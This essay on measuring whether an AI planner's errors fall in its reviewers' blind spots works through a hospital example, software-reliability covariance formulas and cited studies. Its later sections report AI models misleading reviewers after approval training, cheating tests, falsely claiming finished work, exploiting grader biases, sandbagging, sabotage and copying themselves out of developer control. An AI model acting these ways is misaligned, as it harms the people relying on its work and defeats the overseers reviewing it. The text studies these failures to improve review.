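# Measuring whether an AI planner's errors cluster in its reviewers' blind spots

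## The question and the words it needs

AI systems now write plans, programs, proofs and research that a person, a team or another AI model must approve before anyone acts on them. This review protects only against the errors that the reviewers notice. One question in AI safety research is therefore whether an AI system's errors tend to be the ones its reviewers overlook, and how to measure this.

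Suppose a hospital is moving its patient records to a new computer system. An AI system drafts 100 plans, each for one part of the move. Ten of them contain a serious error, such as a step that drops drug allergies from some of the records. Reviewers have an hour for each plan, and the hospital carries out whatever they approve. The hospital can't estimate the harm from the number of errors alone, because an error that reviewers catch leads to a redraft, while one they miss can injure a patient.

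Suppose two AI systems, A and B, each draft 100 plans and get 10 wrong. Reviewers approve 2 of A's wrong plans and 8 of B's. Of each system's 90 sound plans, they approve 85 and mistakenly send back 5.

| | Reviewers approve | Reviewers reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan is right | A: 85, B: 85 | A: 5, B: 5 | 90 each |
| Plan is wrong | A: 2, B: 8 | A: 8, B: 2 | 10 each |

The error rate is the share of all plans that are wrong, 10% for both systems. The miss rate is the share of wrong plans that reviewers approve, 20% for A and 80% for B. The undetected error rate is the share of all plans that are both wrong and approved, 2% for A and 8% for B. Within one batch, the undetected error rate equals the error rate times the miss rate. Across tasks of different kinds, it also depends on whether errors and misses fall on the same tasks, which statisticians express as a covariance. If the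 errors are equally serious, B does four times the damage of A. B also does more damage than a system that gets 30 plans wrong if reviewers catch 27 of them.

Something similar happened at a real hospital, without any AI system. In October 2020, a medical centre for military veterans in Spokane, Washington, switched to new records software. According to VA OIG's *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (2022), a report by the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, doctors who ordered an X-ray or a follow-up visit had to pick a location from a menu, and some of the locations did not match the order. If a doctor picked one of these, the screen showed the order as accepted, but the software sent it to a queue that the hospital's staff could not see. More than 11,000 orders had gone to this queue by June 2021, and a clinical review classified 149 adverse events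 for patients, 2 of them major. The department's health service gave the fault separate scores for severity (major), frequency (frequent) and detectability (very difficult to detect), of which a count of errors would measure only frequency.

### Whose blind spot

The planner is the AI system that proposes a plan, program, proof or piece of research for approval. The reviewer is the person, team or AI model that approves or rejects the proposal. A reviewer's blind spot is a kind of error that the reviewer usually misses, or a kind of task in which the reviewer usually misses errors.

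The definition refers to "a given reviewer" because one reviewer may notice what another overlooks. *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (2025), a study of how reviewers judge the novelty of research papers, describes the reviews of a paper on protein design. Some reviewers mistook certain recombination techniques for new contributions, while those who knew the field's history correctly identified earlier work.

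A reviewer's blind spot depends on time and tools as much as on knowledge. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave reviewers ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and let them write and run their own tests. In a pilot study, reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, all simple, with no large numbers or long strings as inputs. The full test set for each problem had an average of 34. An error that appears only on large inputs would fall in these reviewers' blind spot, but probably wouldn't if they had a whole afternoon. Tools made the difference at the veterans' hospital, where the older records system displayed an alert when an order was invalid and prevented the doctor from signing it.

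AI reviewers also have blind spots. *LitReview Arena* (2026) compared an AI judge's verdicts on scientific literature reviews with those of human experts. The judge, a model from the Qwen family, agreed moderately well with the experts on whether a draft covered the expected papers (a correlation of 0.552), but it had trouble telling high-quality analysis from plausible but incorrect statements. On a chess-style rating scale for overall usefulness, it gave human drafts a score of 310 and GPT-5.2's drafts 2490, although the experts had ranked the human drafts first. This judge is presumably far more likely than the experts to rate a fluent but mistaken draft highly.

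So B's miss rate of 80% depends on these reviewers and the hour they had, as well as on B. It will change if other people review the plans, or if the same people have a day.

An experimenter needs to know which plans are wrong to fill in the table. Ground truth is the verdict that the experimenter treats as correct when scoring the planner and reviewers. Wen and colleagues took it from groups of three to five people who had worked without a time limit on a reading-comprehension task, and they used the full set of tests for programs. The hospital might get it by running each plan on copies of its records. Ground truth can itself be mistaken, which makes every rate computed from it inaccurate.

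### When errors cluster

An 80% miss rate may mean only that migration plans are hard to check in an hour. To find out whether B's errors are unusually hard to catch, the hospital needs to compare them with reference errors, which are errors of similar severity from another source, such as its own engineers or an earlier AI model, shown to the same reviewers under the same conditions. If the reviewers also miss 80% of the engineers' errors, B's errors are no harder to catch than the engineers', and the hospital needs better review in general. If they miss 30% of the engineers' errors, B's errors cluster in the reviewers' blind spots, meaning they fall there more often than reference errors do. The size of the clustering is the excess miss rate, which is the miss rate on the planner's own errors minus the miss rate on reference errors, here 50 percentage points.

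One suspected cause is approval training, which rewards a model for outputs that human raters, or a model of those raters, judge to be good. In the most common version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs and developers train a second model to predict those ratings. Developers then adjust the original model so that its outputs get high predicted ratings. An error lowers the rating only if raters notice it.

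Wen and colleagues tried to measure the effect by showing reviewers a model's answers from before and after such training. They counted misses only on questions that both versions had got wrong, so the earlier version's mistakes served, in effect, as reference errors. On the reading task, where the training reward came from general human preferences, reviewers approved 46.7% of wrong answers before training and 70.2% after it. For programs, this share, which the researchers call the false positive rate, rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The excess miss rate was therefore 23.5 points for reading and 18.3 points for programs.

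These sizes deserve little trust. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found in the code that training had cut the stories so short that roughly 86 to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model was not given the story at all. A planner trained this way can hardly learn to be right, so most of what it can learn is how to sound right. When they fixed these faults in one of the reading set-ups, and also switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human reviews, and they accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The original experiment is still useful for showing how to compute clustering, but it is a poor guide to how much clustering ordinary training produces.

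### Accidents and sabotage

Writers on AI safety more often sort planners by intent. A fallible planner makes errors by accident, while an adversarial planner chooses its errors so that they will pass review. Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* gives the example of an employer checking an employee's code. The check may be good enough to catch every accidental bug but still miss bugs the employee is trying to hide. That check is enough if the employer has separate grounds for thinking the employee is hiding nothing. Otherwise, Carlsmith argues, review has to meet a higher standard.

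Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured a related contrast in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They ran AI models at least 30 times on most tasks and split the error into bias, which stays the same from run to run, and variance, which changes. Variance made up a larger share of the error the longer the models reasoned or acted, so the researchers predict failures that resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The result bears on what sort of planner to expect, but not directly on what reviewers will catch. A planner might drop the allergy records from every draft, in a place where everyone would notice, or from one draft in thirty, in a table that no reviewer opens.

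A planner can also make errors that are hard for reviewers to spot without intending to subvert review. Carlsmith classes sycophancy, in which an AI's output plays to its evaluators' biases and flaws, as a failure that can occur without scheming, meaning without the AI strategically working against its overseers. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that optimisation for approval can concentrate errors where reviewers are least likely to catch them, even without scheming. Such a planner is fallible rather than adversarial in its intent, but the errors that get past review may look much like an adversary's work.

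The claim under examination is therefore that reviewers may learn more from how a planner's errors line up with their blind spots than from asking which kind of planner they face. This has some immediate appeal for the hospital. Once it knows that 8 of B's 10 errors get through, and that most of them involve, say, converting drug doses, it can bring in a pharmacist, lengthen the reviews or rehearse that step on test records. The counts are the same whether or not B made the errors on purpose.

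However, a planner that chooses errors that will pass review can choose different ones once the pharmacist arrives, and it may behave well whenever it recognises a test. Carlsmith makes this point about sabotage, which an AI can adapt to a wider range of checks and a longer period than an attempt to get a good rating. The claim therefore depends on how well the error pattern that reviewers measured last month still holds today.

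### Errors in nobody's records

The table above includes information that no hospital has. A hospital's own files would show 87 approvals and 13 rejections for A, and 93 approvals and 7 rejections for B. If staff recheck the rejected plans and remove the false alarms, the files will list 8 errors by A and 2 by B, so B will look like the more careful planner. The 8 missed errors that would correct this impression aren't recorded anywhere, because everyone who looked at those plans thought they were fine. The hospital also can't work out a miss rate from its files, since missed errors belong in both the numerator and the denominator. A second reviewer with the same training, the same hour and the same tools may overlook the same things.

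At the veterans' hospital, the first sign of the fault came from outside the ordering process, when patients asked about scans that nobody had scheduled. A radiology technician reported the missing orders four days after the switch, and the next day the supplier's staff found more than 2,000 of them. Even after the fault was widely known, the official count could be far too low. At a meeting in June 2022, the head of the records programme said the queue averaged 28 orders, but VA OIG inspectors found 522 in it that morning.

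Quality control can also miss errors in research. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) reports a recheck of 100 annotations that had already passed quality assurance. The annotators had read machine-learning papers and recorded how each paper's data was produced. The recheck, which used outputs from the AI model GPT-4.1 mini, marked 26% of the annotations as incorrect. Nothing in the earlier records distinguished these from the rest. The 26% figure is an estimate, since the recheck relied on a fallible model.

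There are five ways around this difficulty. Experimenters can plant errors and count how many reviewers find, as *FLAWS* (2025) did with scientific papers. A hospital can ask stronger experts, whose verdicts played no part in training the planner or approving its output, to recheck a sample of what reviewers passed. It can compare the planner's error rate on work that reviewers can inspect with its error rate on work where only a hidden check applies. If several reviewers check the same plans separately, it can use the overlap between their lists of errors to estimate how many errors they all missed. Finally, it can use errors that come to light after approval. For example, SPOT, a collection listed in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), contains 91 errors from 83 papers, all acknowledged by the papers' authors.

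## A formula for the errors that review lets through

To use any of these methods, the hospital has to know how errors and misses combine into harm. Software engineers worked out most of the arithmetic decades ago while trying to make programs reliable enough for jobs such as flight control. Some proposed having several teams write the same program without talking to one another, running all the programs on each input, and taking the majority answer. If the programs fail independently, meaning that one program's failure on an input doesn't make another's more likely, two programs that each fail once in 1,000 inputs will fail together once in a million.

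### Why separately written programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that keeping the teams apart does not make their programs fail independently. For each input, they considered what share of all the programmers who might write the program would get that input wrong, which later writers call the input's difficulty. Separately written programs fail independently only if every input is equally difficult, which is rarely true.

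Their illustration uses two similar coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another condition 60%. If the condition is picked at random for each toss of the pair, each coin lands tails half the time overall, so independence would give two tails in 25% of tosses. The true figure is the average of 16% and 36%, or 26%. When one coin lands tails, the 60% condition becomes a little more likely, and so do tails on the other coin. In the same way, a program's failure is evidence that the input was a hard one. In general:

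> share of inputs on which both programs fail = (mean difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The variance measures how much difficulty differs from input to input. It can't be negative, so anyone who assumes independence will be too optimistic, sometimes by a lot. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give a made-up example with five possible inputs. One of them arrives 99% of the time, and every program handles it correctly. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If two such programs failed independently, both would fail on about 0.003% of inputs, but in the example both fail on 0.37%, about 110 times as often.

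The same review describes an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of one program. In a million tests, versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Groups of three versions that took a majority vote were still, on average, about ten times as reliable as single versions.

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends the model to teams that use different methods. An input can then be hard for one team and easy for the other, so the model replaces the variance with a covariance. The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one team tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. If it is negative, the teams' programs fail together less often than they would if their failures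 were independent.

### Errors and misses across tasks

A planner and its reviewers do different jobs, but the same arithmetic applies. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, analysed a system in which one program does the work and a second, the checker, inspects each output and raises an alarm if it finds a fault. They describe the checker by its coverage, the share of the first program's failures that it flags, which equals one minus the miss rate.

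For any task, let *e* be the probability that the planner gets it wrong, and let *m* be the probability that reviewers approve the output if it is wrong. The probability that the output is both wrong and approved is *e* times *m*. The undetected error rate is the average of this product over all the tasks, counting each task as often as it comes up. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so:

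> undetected error rate = (mean error rate × mean miss rate) + covariance of the two across tasks

In an invented example, half of the hospital's migration plans concern simple records, and half concern records that several old systems stored in different ways.

| | Planner errs | Reviewers miss an error | Wrong and approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple half | 2% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Complicated half | 18% | 70% | 12.6% |
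| Average over all tasks | 10% | 40% | 6.4% |

Multiplying the average error rate by the average miss rate gives 4 undetected errors per 100 plans, but the true number is 6.4. The difference of 2.4 comes from the covariance between the two rates. On the complicated half of the plans, the error rate is 8 percentage points above its mean and the miss rate is 30 points above its mean. On the simple half, both rates are below their means by the same amounts. The product of the deviations is 0.08 × 0.30 = 0.024 in each half, so the covariance is 0.024, or 2.4 errors per 100 plans.

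The planner's overall miss rate is 64%, because reviewers approve 6.4 of its 10 errors. The 40% in the table is an average over tasks, most of which contain no error. Popov and Strigini warn that testers often divide inputs into classes, estimate coverage in each class and weight the estimates by how often each class occurs. The result is wrong whenever covariance is not zero, and because nobody knows the sign of the covariance in advance, it isn't a safe upper or lower limit either. The hospital should instead weight each class by the number of errors the planner makes in it. In the example, nine-tenths of the errors come from the complicated half, so the miss rate is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 70% = 64%.

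### Hard tasks and convincing mistakes

Records that are confusing to migrate are probably also confusing to check, whoever draws up the plan, so a positive covariance alone is not a reason to suspect the planner. Suppose the hospital's engineers get 4% of the simple plans and 16% of the complicated ones wrong. Their overall error rate is 10%, the same as the planner's. If reviewers miss the same share of the engineers' errors as of the planner's on each half, 5.8 of every 100 plans are wrong and approved. The engineers' miss rate is then 58%, so the planner's excess miss rate is only 6 points.

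The planner in this example has a higher miss rate because more of its errors fall on tasks that are hard to review. A planner's miss rate can also be higher because its wrong answer to a particular task looks right. Popov and Strigini give the example of a program that computes the sine of a number. Their checker raises an alarm if the output exceeds 1 or exceeds the input by more than a small margin. It would flag an output of 1.3, but it would pass 0.5 where the right answer is 0.8. Two programs could therefore fail on the same inputs and still have very different miss rates, depending on which wrong outputs they produce.

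Their equation for coverage therefore includes outputs as well as tasks:

> coverage = 1 − [Σₓ Q(x) Σᵧ L(x,y) ω(x,y)] ÷ [Σₓ Q(x) θ(x)]

Q(x) is how often task *x* comes up, and L(x,y) is how often the planner responds to it with output *y*. ω(x,y) is 1 if that output is wrong and the checker passes it, and 0 otherwise. θ(x) is the planner's error rate on the task. The numerator is the undetected error rate and the denominator is the overall error rate, so their ratio is the miss rate.

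To see the effect of convincing mistakes alone, suppose a planner errs as often as the engineers on both halves, 4% and 16%. Its mistakes on the complicated half are more convincing than theirs, so reviewers miss 85% of them instead of 70%. The undetected error rate is then 7%, and the planner's miss rate is 70%, 12 points above the engineers'. Comparing where the planner and the engineers err would explain none of this difference.

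If errors gather on tasks that are hard to review, the hospital can identify those tasks from past projects and give them more time, or have engineers do them. If the errors are convincing mistakes, the type of task is less useful for predicting them, and the hospital needs a check that doesn't depend on how the plan reads, such as running the plan on copies of the records.

Comparing the planner with its reference on the same tasks helps to distinguish errors that are harder to spot from tasks that are harder to review. Wen and colleagues compared wrong answers to the same questions before and after approval training, so the rise they found in the miss rate can't come from a shift towards questions that are harder to review. But approval training could plausibly also cause such a shift, if it removes errors mainly on the tasks that raters find easy to check.

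### Sorting errors by kind

A hospital will rarely have enough attempts at any one task to estimate that task's error rate. It may be easier to sort errors into kinds, such as missing records or wrong drug doses, and measure how often reviewers miss each kind.

The planner's miss rate is then the miss rate for each kind, averaged in proportion to the planner's own mix of errors. The miss rate on reference errors uses the same figures with the reference mix. For each kind, divide its share of the planner's errors by its share of the reference errors. This ratio measures how far the planner over-produces that kind. Its average over the reference errors is always 1, because the shares in each mix add up to 100%. Applying the rule for the average of a product again gives:

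> planner's miss rate = miss rate on reference errors + covariance between over-production and miss rate

The covariance, taken over the reference errors, is the excess miss rate. It is positive if the planner over-produces the kinds of error that reviewers tend to miss. In another invented example, the reference errors come from an engineer:

| Kind of error | Reviewers miss | Share of engineer's errors | Share of planner's errors | Over-production |
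|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing records | 10% | 60% | 20% | 0.33 |
| Steps in the wrong order | 40% | 30% | 30% | 1 |
| Wrong dose units | 80% | 10% | 50% | 5 |

Reviewers miss 26% of the engineer's errors and 54% of the planner's, so the covariance is 28 points. If the planner makes 10 errors and the engineer makes 20 on the same amount of work, reviewers miss 5.4 of the planner's and 5.2 of the engineer's, so the planner leaves slightly more undetected errors despite making half as many.

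This calculation assumes that reviewers miss a planner's dose error as often as an engineer's. If the planner's dose errors are better hidden, the kinds of error are too broad, and the hospital has to add the difference in miss rates within each kind. The covariance formula also fails if the planner makes a kind of error that never occurs in the reference, because the ratio would divide by zero. This could easily happen with an AI system whose mistakes are unlike a person's. In that case, the hospital can still measure the two miss rates directly and subtract one from the other.

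### An experiment with railway signals

*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applied the earlier models to reviewers. It replaced the difficulty of an input with the difficulty of finding a fault, which is the probability that a given method of checking misses it. If two people check a program separately by the same method, the share of faults that both miss is the square of the mean difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty. If they use different methods, the share is the product of the two mean difficulties plus the covariance between the two difficulties.

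The paper estimates these quantities from an earlier experiment on software for railway signals. Psychologists taught 88 computer science students the principles of signalling, then trained half to read the code for faults and half to test what the program did. Each student examined two simulated signalling programs, each with eight planted faults taken from ones the experimenters had seen at real signalling contractors. Either method could in principle reveal all the faults. After exclusions, the data covered 27 code checkers and 36 testers.

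| Share of faults missed | Program 1 | Program 2 | Both programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code check | 41.2% | 44.0% | 42.6% |
| One test | 47.2% | 49.3% | 48.3% |
| Two code checks | 23.5% | 25.3% | 24.4% |
| Two tests | 28.2% | 32.9% | 30.6% |
| One check and one test | 19.9% | 17.9% | 18.9% |
| One check and one test, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% | 20.6% |

Across both programs, a single code check missed 42.6% of the faults. If a second code check were independent of the first, the two together would miss about 18%, but the estimate is 24.4%. The faults that survive a first check are mostly the ones that code checkers find hard, so a second code checker tends to miss them too. Replacing the second code checker with a tester lowers the share missed to 18.9%, although testers are worse than code checkers on average.

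The methods complemented each other especially well on Program 2, where the covariance was negative. One of its faults escaped 94% of the testers but only 15% of the code checkers. Another escaped 81% of the code checkers but only 28% of the testers. On Program 1, the covariance was slightly positive. Each program had only eight faults, so the difference between the programs may mostly reflect which faults were chosen. The participants were students, and the researchers calculated the figures for pairs from individual results rather than observing pairs.

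The experiment also provides a real example of the sums by kind of error. Four of the sixteen faults involved labels that describe a train's route over sections of track. Code checkers missed 70.4% of these and 33.3% of the others, while testers missed 29.2% of the label faults and 54.6% of the others. Littlewood and colleagues then projected the results to a new program in which label faults make up half of the total instead of a quarter. The code checkers' miss rate rises from 42.6% to 51.9% and the testers' falls from 48.3% to 41.9%, so the code checkers become the worse reviewers even though each group's miss rate for each kind of fault stays the same. Compared with the original faults, the new mix clusters in the code checkers' blind spots and has a negative excess miss rate for the testers.

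Grouping faults into broad kinds can also make a second review look more useful than it is. When the researchers treated all faults of one kind as equally hard to find, they estimated that 20.7% of faults would get past two code checks, instead of 24.4%. The lower estimate left out some of the variation in difficulty that makes repeated checks less effective. For one check and one test, the estimate barely changed.

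The hospital can expect the same pattern if it sends its planner's work to a second team with the same training as the first. Of the 10 errors in the three-kind example, 5.4 survive the first review, and 4 of these are wrong dose units. If the second team misses each kind at the same rate as the first, 3.7 errors remain, compared with the 2.9 expected if the two reviews were independent. Even 3.7 may be too low, because it assumes that the two teams' misses are unrelated within each kind of error. *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* (Salako and Strigini, 2013) points out that supposedly separate programming teams often have the same education or use the same reference books, and reviewers may too.

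A pharmacist would probably help more than a second general team, since most of the remaining errors are dose errors. But the 2001 review by Littlewood and colleagues notes that a second, different method can be so much weaker than the first that using the first one twice would work better.

### Changing the planner

The railway projection shows why the hospital can't assume that reviewers have a single miss rate that holds from one project to the next. Popov and Strigini argue that a checker's coverage can't be defined without assuming some distribution of errors for it to check. If the tasks or the program's faults change, coverage could in principle take any value from 0 to 1. They consider the extremes unlikely, but they want anyone who applies an old estimate in a new setting to explain why it should still be roughly right. They raise the same objection to estimates based on artificially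 injected faults.

A new planner can therefore make fewer errors and still leave more of them undetected. Popov and Strigini describe how an ordinary bug fix could have this effect. A programmer removes a fault that the checker always caught and, in doing so, introduces a rarer one that the checker can't detect. The program now fails less often, but the checker misses every failure the new fault causes. A new version is certain to help, or at least do no harm, only if it fixes some of the old version's failures without adding any. A new AI model seldom comes with such a guarantee, even if its average score is much higher.

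In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (2022) observed a similar effect in simulated driving. A machine-learning controller drove the vehicle, and a separate safety monitor checked for hazards and triggered emergency action. Improving the controller could make the monitor less effective. In some cases, further training made the controller's driving safer but the vehicle as a whole less safe. A simulation can show that this is possible, but not how often it happens with planners and human reviewers.

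The hospital therefore needs to measure the miss rate again whenever it changes the planner. In the example with three kinds of error, the miss rate for the engineer's errors is 26%. If the hospital applied that rate to the planner's 10 errors, it would expect review to miss 2.6 of them, less than half the true figure of 5.4.

### Weighting errors by severity

The calculations so far count a misspelt ward name and a tenfold overdose as one error each. Software faults also vary enormously in how much they matter. The 2001 review by Littlewood and colleagues cites data on large IBM systems, in which a third of the known faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years. Fixing all of those faults would have cut the number of known faults by a third but barely made the systems more reliable.

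In the 2000 paper, Littlewood and colleagues therefore repeat their analysis, weighting each fault by how often it makes the program fail. The results have the same form, but the averages, variances and covariances are now weighted. The hospital could weight each error by the harm it would cause if nobody caught it. The expected undetected harm is then the sum of each error's harm times the probability that reviewers miss it.

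The weights can reverse a comparison. Return to the planner with 10 errors and the engineer with 20, and suppose that missing records, wrongly ordered steps and wrong dose units do different amounts of harm:

| Harm from one error of each kind, in that order | Planner's undetected harm | Engineer's undetected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| 1, 2, 10 | 42.6 | 22.0 |
| 10, 2, 1 | 8.4 | 18.4 |

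The planner does almost twice the engineer's damage if dose errors are the most harmful kind, but less than half if missing records are. The excess miss rate by count is 28 points in every row, so the hospital can't use it to choose between the planner and the engineer.

The calculation also assumes, as the 2000 paper does, that whoever finds an error corrects it. A redraft may contain a new error, and reviewers may be less careful the second time they see a plan.

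### Why a correlation coefficient can mislead

A correlation coefficient rescales the covariance to lie between −1 and 1, which removes information that the hospital needs. In the example with simple and complicated plans, the correlation between error rate and miss rate across tasks is exactly 1 for both the planner and the engineers, because both err more on the half where reviewers miss more. Yet reviewers miss 64% of the planner's errors and 58% of the engineers'. Eckhardt and Lee also doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture how programs fail together, since the probability of a shared failure varies with the input.

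The problem is worse when two planners have different error rates. Suppose reviewers miss every error on 40 of 100 tasks and catch every error on the other 60. A careful planner gets 2 tasks wrong, both among the 40. A careless planner gets 40 tasks wrong, 24 of them among the 40. All of the careful planner's errors fall in the reviewers' blind spot, compared with 60% of the careless planner's. But the correlation between getting a task wrong and the task being in the blind spot is lower for the careful planner (0.17) than for the careless one (0.33). The careful planner's correlation is low even though reviewers catch neither of its errors, because 2 errors can cover only a small part of a 40-task blind spot.

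The careless planner's errors cluster less, but the correlations would lead the hospital to conclude the opposite. The careless planner leaves more errors undetected, 24 against 2, only because it makes twenty times as many. The error rate and the miss rate separate how often a planner makes errors from how often reviewers miss them, whereas the correlation mixes the two. Measures of how much AI models' mistakes overlap face the same problem when the models differ in accuracy.

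## Whether a planner's intent matters once its error pattern is known

None of these formulas includes the planner's motives. This suggests an argument for measuring the error pattern and setting intent aside:

1. With the tasks, reviewers and stakes held fixed, the loss depends only on which errors occur, how severe they are and which ones reviewers miss.
2. Two planners with the same joint pattern of errors, severity and misses therefore cause the same expected loss, whatever their motives.
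3. Errors can cluster strongly in reviewers' blind spots without any intent to cause harm.
4. So, in that fixed setting, reviewers should estimate the pattern.

The argument holds up fairly well while the setting stays fixed, but hospitals change their reviewers, checklists and projects.

### Harms that a table of errors can leave out

Premise 1 is close to a definition, provided that "errors" covers more than wrong steps in individual plans. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI systems with opposing personas analysed the same research questions and reached opposing conclusions. An AI reviewer checked for major methodological errors and passed the two sides at similar rates on all four datasets. Three human reviewers with PhD-level training then checked 40 of the analyses, and at least two of the three passed 31 of them. The analyses that passed came from both sides of each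 question.

A planner that favoured one software supplier could do something similar. Whenever the hospital had several reasonable options, the planner could propose the one that suited the supplier, and reviewers who looked at one plan at a time would find nothing wrong. To keep premise 1, the hospital would have to count the pattern of favouring the supplier as an error in itself.

Errors in different plans can also combine. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each offer evidence that a new AI model is safe. Each paper may be correct within its stated uncertainty, but if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI models behave, they can all be wrong. In the hospital, suppose two systems each hold a copy of patients' drug allergies, a separate plan moves each copy, and the planner loses the copy in 10% of such plans. If its errors are independent, it loses both copies 1%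 of the time. If it repeats every error in both plans, it loses both copies 10% of the time. The "joint pattern" in premise 2 therefore has to include which errors occur together.

Some harms involve no wrong plan. Carlsmith points out that a scheming AI might withhold good work it could do, which AI researchers call sandbagging. A planner that always proposed a slow, expensive migration would have no errors on record unless the hospital knew it could do better. He also lists dangers outside the reviewed work, such as an AI copying itself out of its developer's control. Premise 1 covers only harm from plans the hospital approves and carries out.

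### Identical records, different risks

Premise 2 follows from premise 1 if "the same pattern" means the same probabilities on every task the planners will face. But the hospital has only a record of past plans. Suppose two planners make the same accidental errors, and one of them also sabotages one plan in 1,000. The saboteur's first 100 plans have a 90% chance of including no sabotage. The two records could look identical, even if a single act of sabotage would do more damage than all the accidental errors together.

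A careless planner can also make rare and disastrous errors, but unlike a saboteur, it has no particular reason to make them where they will do the most damage. A saboteur might make no errors in a year of routine migrations, then corrupt the intensive care unit's records when it gets the chance. Premise 2 is true of the planners' real error patterns, but the hospital may not be able to tell from a short record whether those patterns are the same.

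### How errors could cluster without intent

Premise 3 is an empirical claim, and Bowkis and colleagues make a detailed case for it. They consider AI agents that research the safety of the next generation of AI, and argue that people would find these agents' errors harder to catch than those of human researchers. They set aside scheming, but not isolated misbehaviour such as reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating, for example by rigging the tests its code has to pass.

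Their main reason is that approval training tends to leave the errors that people overlook. AI agents may also make mistakes that a person wouldn't. For example, an agent might name a file *scheming_test.py*, which would reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test. Agents that share training data and methods are also likely to share mistakes, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among people. They can also produce so much research that reviewers rush, and so many studies that hidden links between the studies become hard to trace. In the longer run, safety may depend on arguments that people can't follow.

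These are arguments rather than measurements. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures for impossible coding tasks, on which the AI model Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Those figures measure how often the models misbehaved, not how often a reviewer would have been fooled. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are relatively easy to catch now, but they expect this to change as agents take on work that is harder to verify.

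The baseline for this comparison is human researchers' errors, and reviewers miss many of those too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, describes a trial in which 203 peer reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and 68% of the reviewers didn't notice that the results didn't support the conclusions. In another trial, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine major errors, and short training courses helped only modestly.

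### Experiments with AI graders

Some measurements support the argument about approval. Some come from Wen and colleagues' experiment with human reviewers. Much of the rest come from training in which an AI grader marks each answer against a list of criteria and the model earns a reward for every criterion marked as met. The grader's verdicts take little effort to collect, so researchers can track how the model's errors change throughout training.

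*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a testbed in which researchers plant a known bias in the grader, then observe whether training leads the model to exploit it. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders, models came to exploit planted biases after 68 to 478 training steps. They took longer to exploit biases that had less to do with the task, and never exploited two of the eight. Because the experimenters create the blind spot, they know where it is and can see the model's outputs move into it. The two exceptions suggest that training doesn't lead models to exploit every blind spot.

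*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies graders' natural mistakes. The researchers used a panel of stronger models to check the criteria that a grader began to mark as met during training. With a fairly strong grader, the panel rejected 15 to 21% of these new marks on medical questions and 19 to 28% on science questions, with no upward trend. *Checking the Checkers* reports that under a weak medical grader, the share of new marks that were wrong grew from 39% to 65%. On a separate medical benchmark, the score of the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

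The rise from 39% to 65% is consistent with premise 3 but doesn't establish it. The researchers measured the share of approvals that were wrong, whereas the miss rate is the share of wrong answers that get approved. If a model soon meets every criterion it can honestly meet, most new approvals after that will be wrong, even if the grader is no more likely than before to approve a wrong answer. An AI grader's blind spots may also differ from a hospital reviewer's.

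*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to make precise the claim that a model that exploits its grader intends to deceive it. Under the paper's definition, an agent intended an outcome of its action if a different action, guaranteed to produce the same outcome, would have been just as good for the agent. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

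Suppose a planner submits a wrong dose conversion that looks right. If a correct conversion with guaranteed approval would have suited it just as well, the planner intended to get approval, and the error was a side effect. A saboteur would not settle for the correct conversion, because it wants the wrong dose to reach patients. Premise 3 requires only planners that seek approval or planners that intend nothing.

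### Are strange mistakes harder to see?

Bowkis and colleagues' point about mistakes unlike human ones could also work in the opposite direction, because a mistake that no person would make may look odd and attract attention. For example, a reviewer who glances at a list of files can easily notice *scheming_test.py*.

Some recent AI agents have made errors that others could see. In the two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), AI reviewing tools reliably rejected the papers that agents drafted. When the agents reviewed their own work blind, they broadly agreed with human experts about many of its limitations. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes four incidents in which research agents gamed their scoring. In two, the agents had stated the exploit in their reports before the operator found it in the scores.

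This evidence has two weaknesses. A reviewer that rejected everything would also have rejected the agents' drafts, so the rejections don't show that the tools can recognise good work. The count of gaming incidents also includes only those the operator found.

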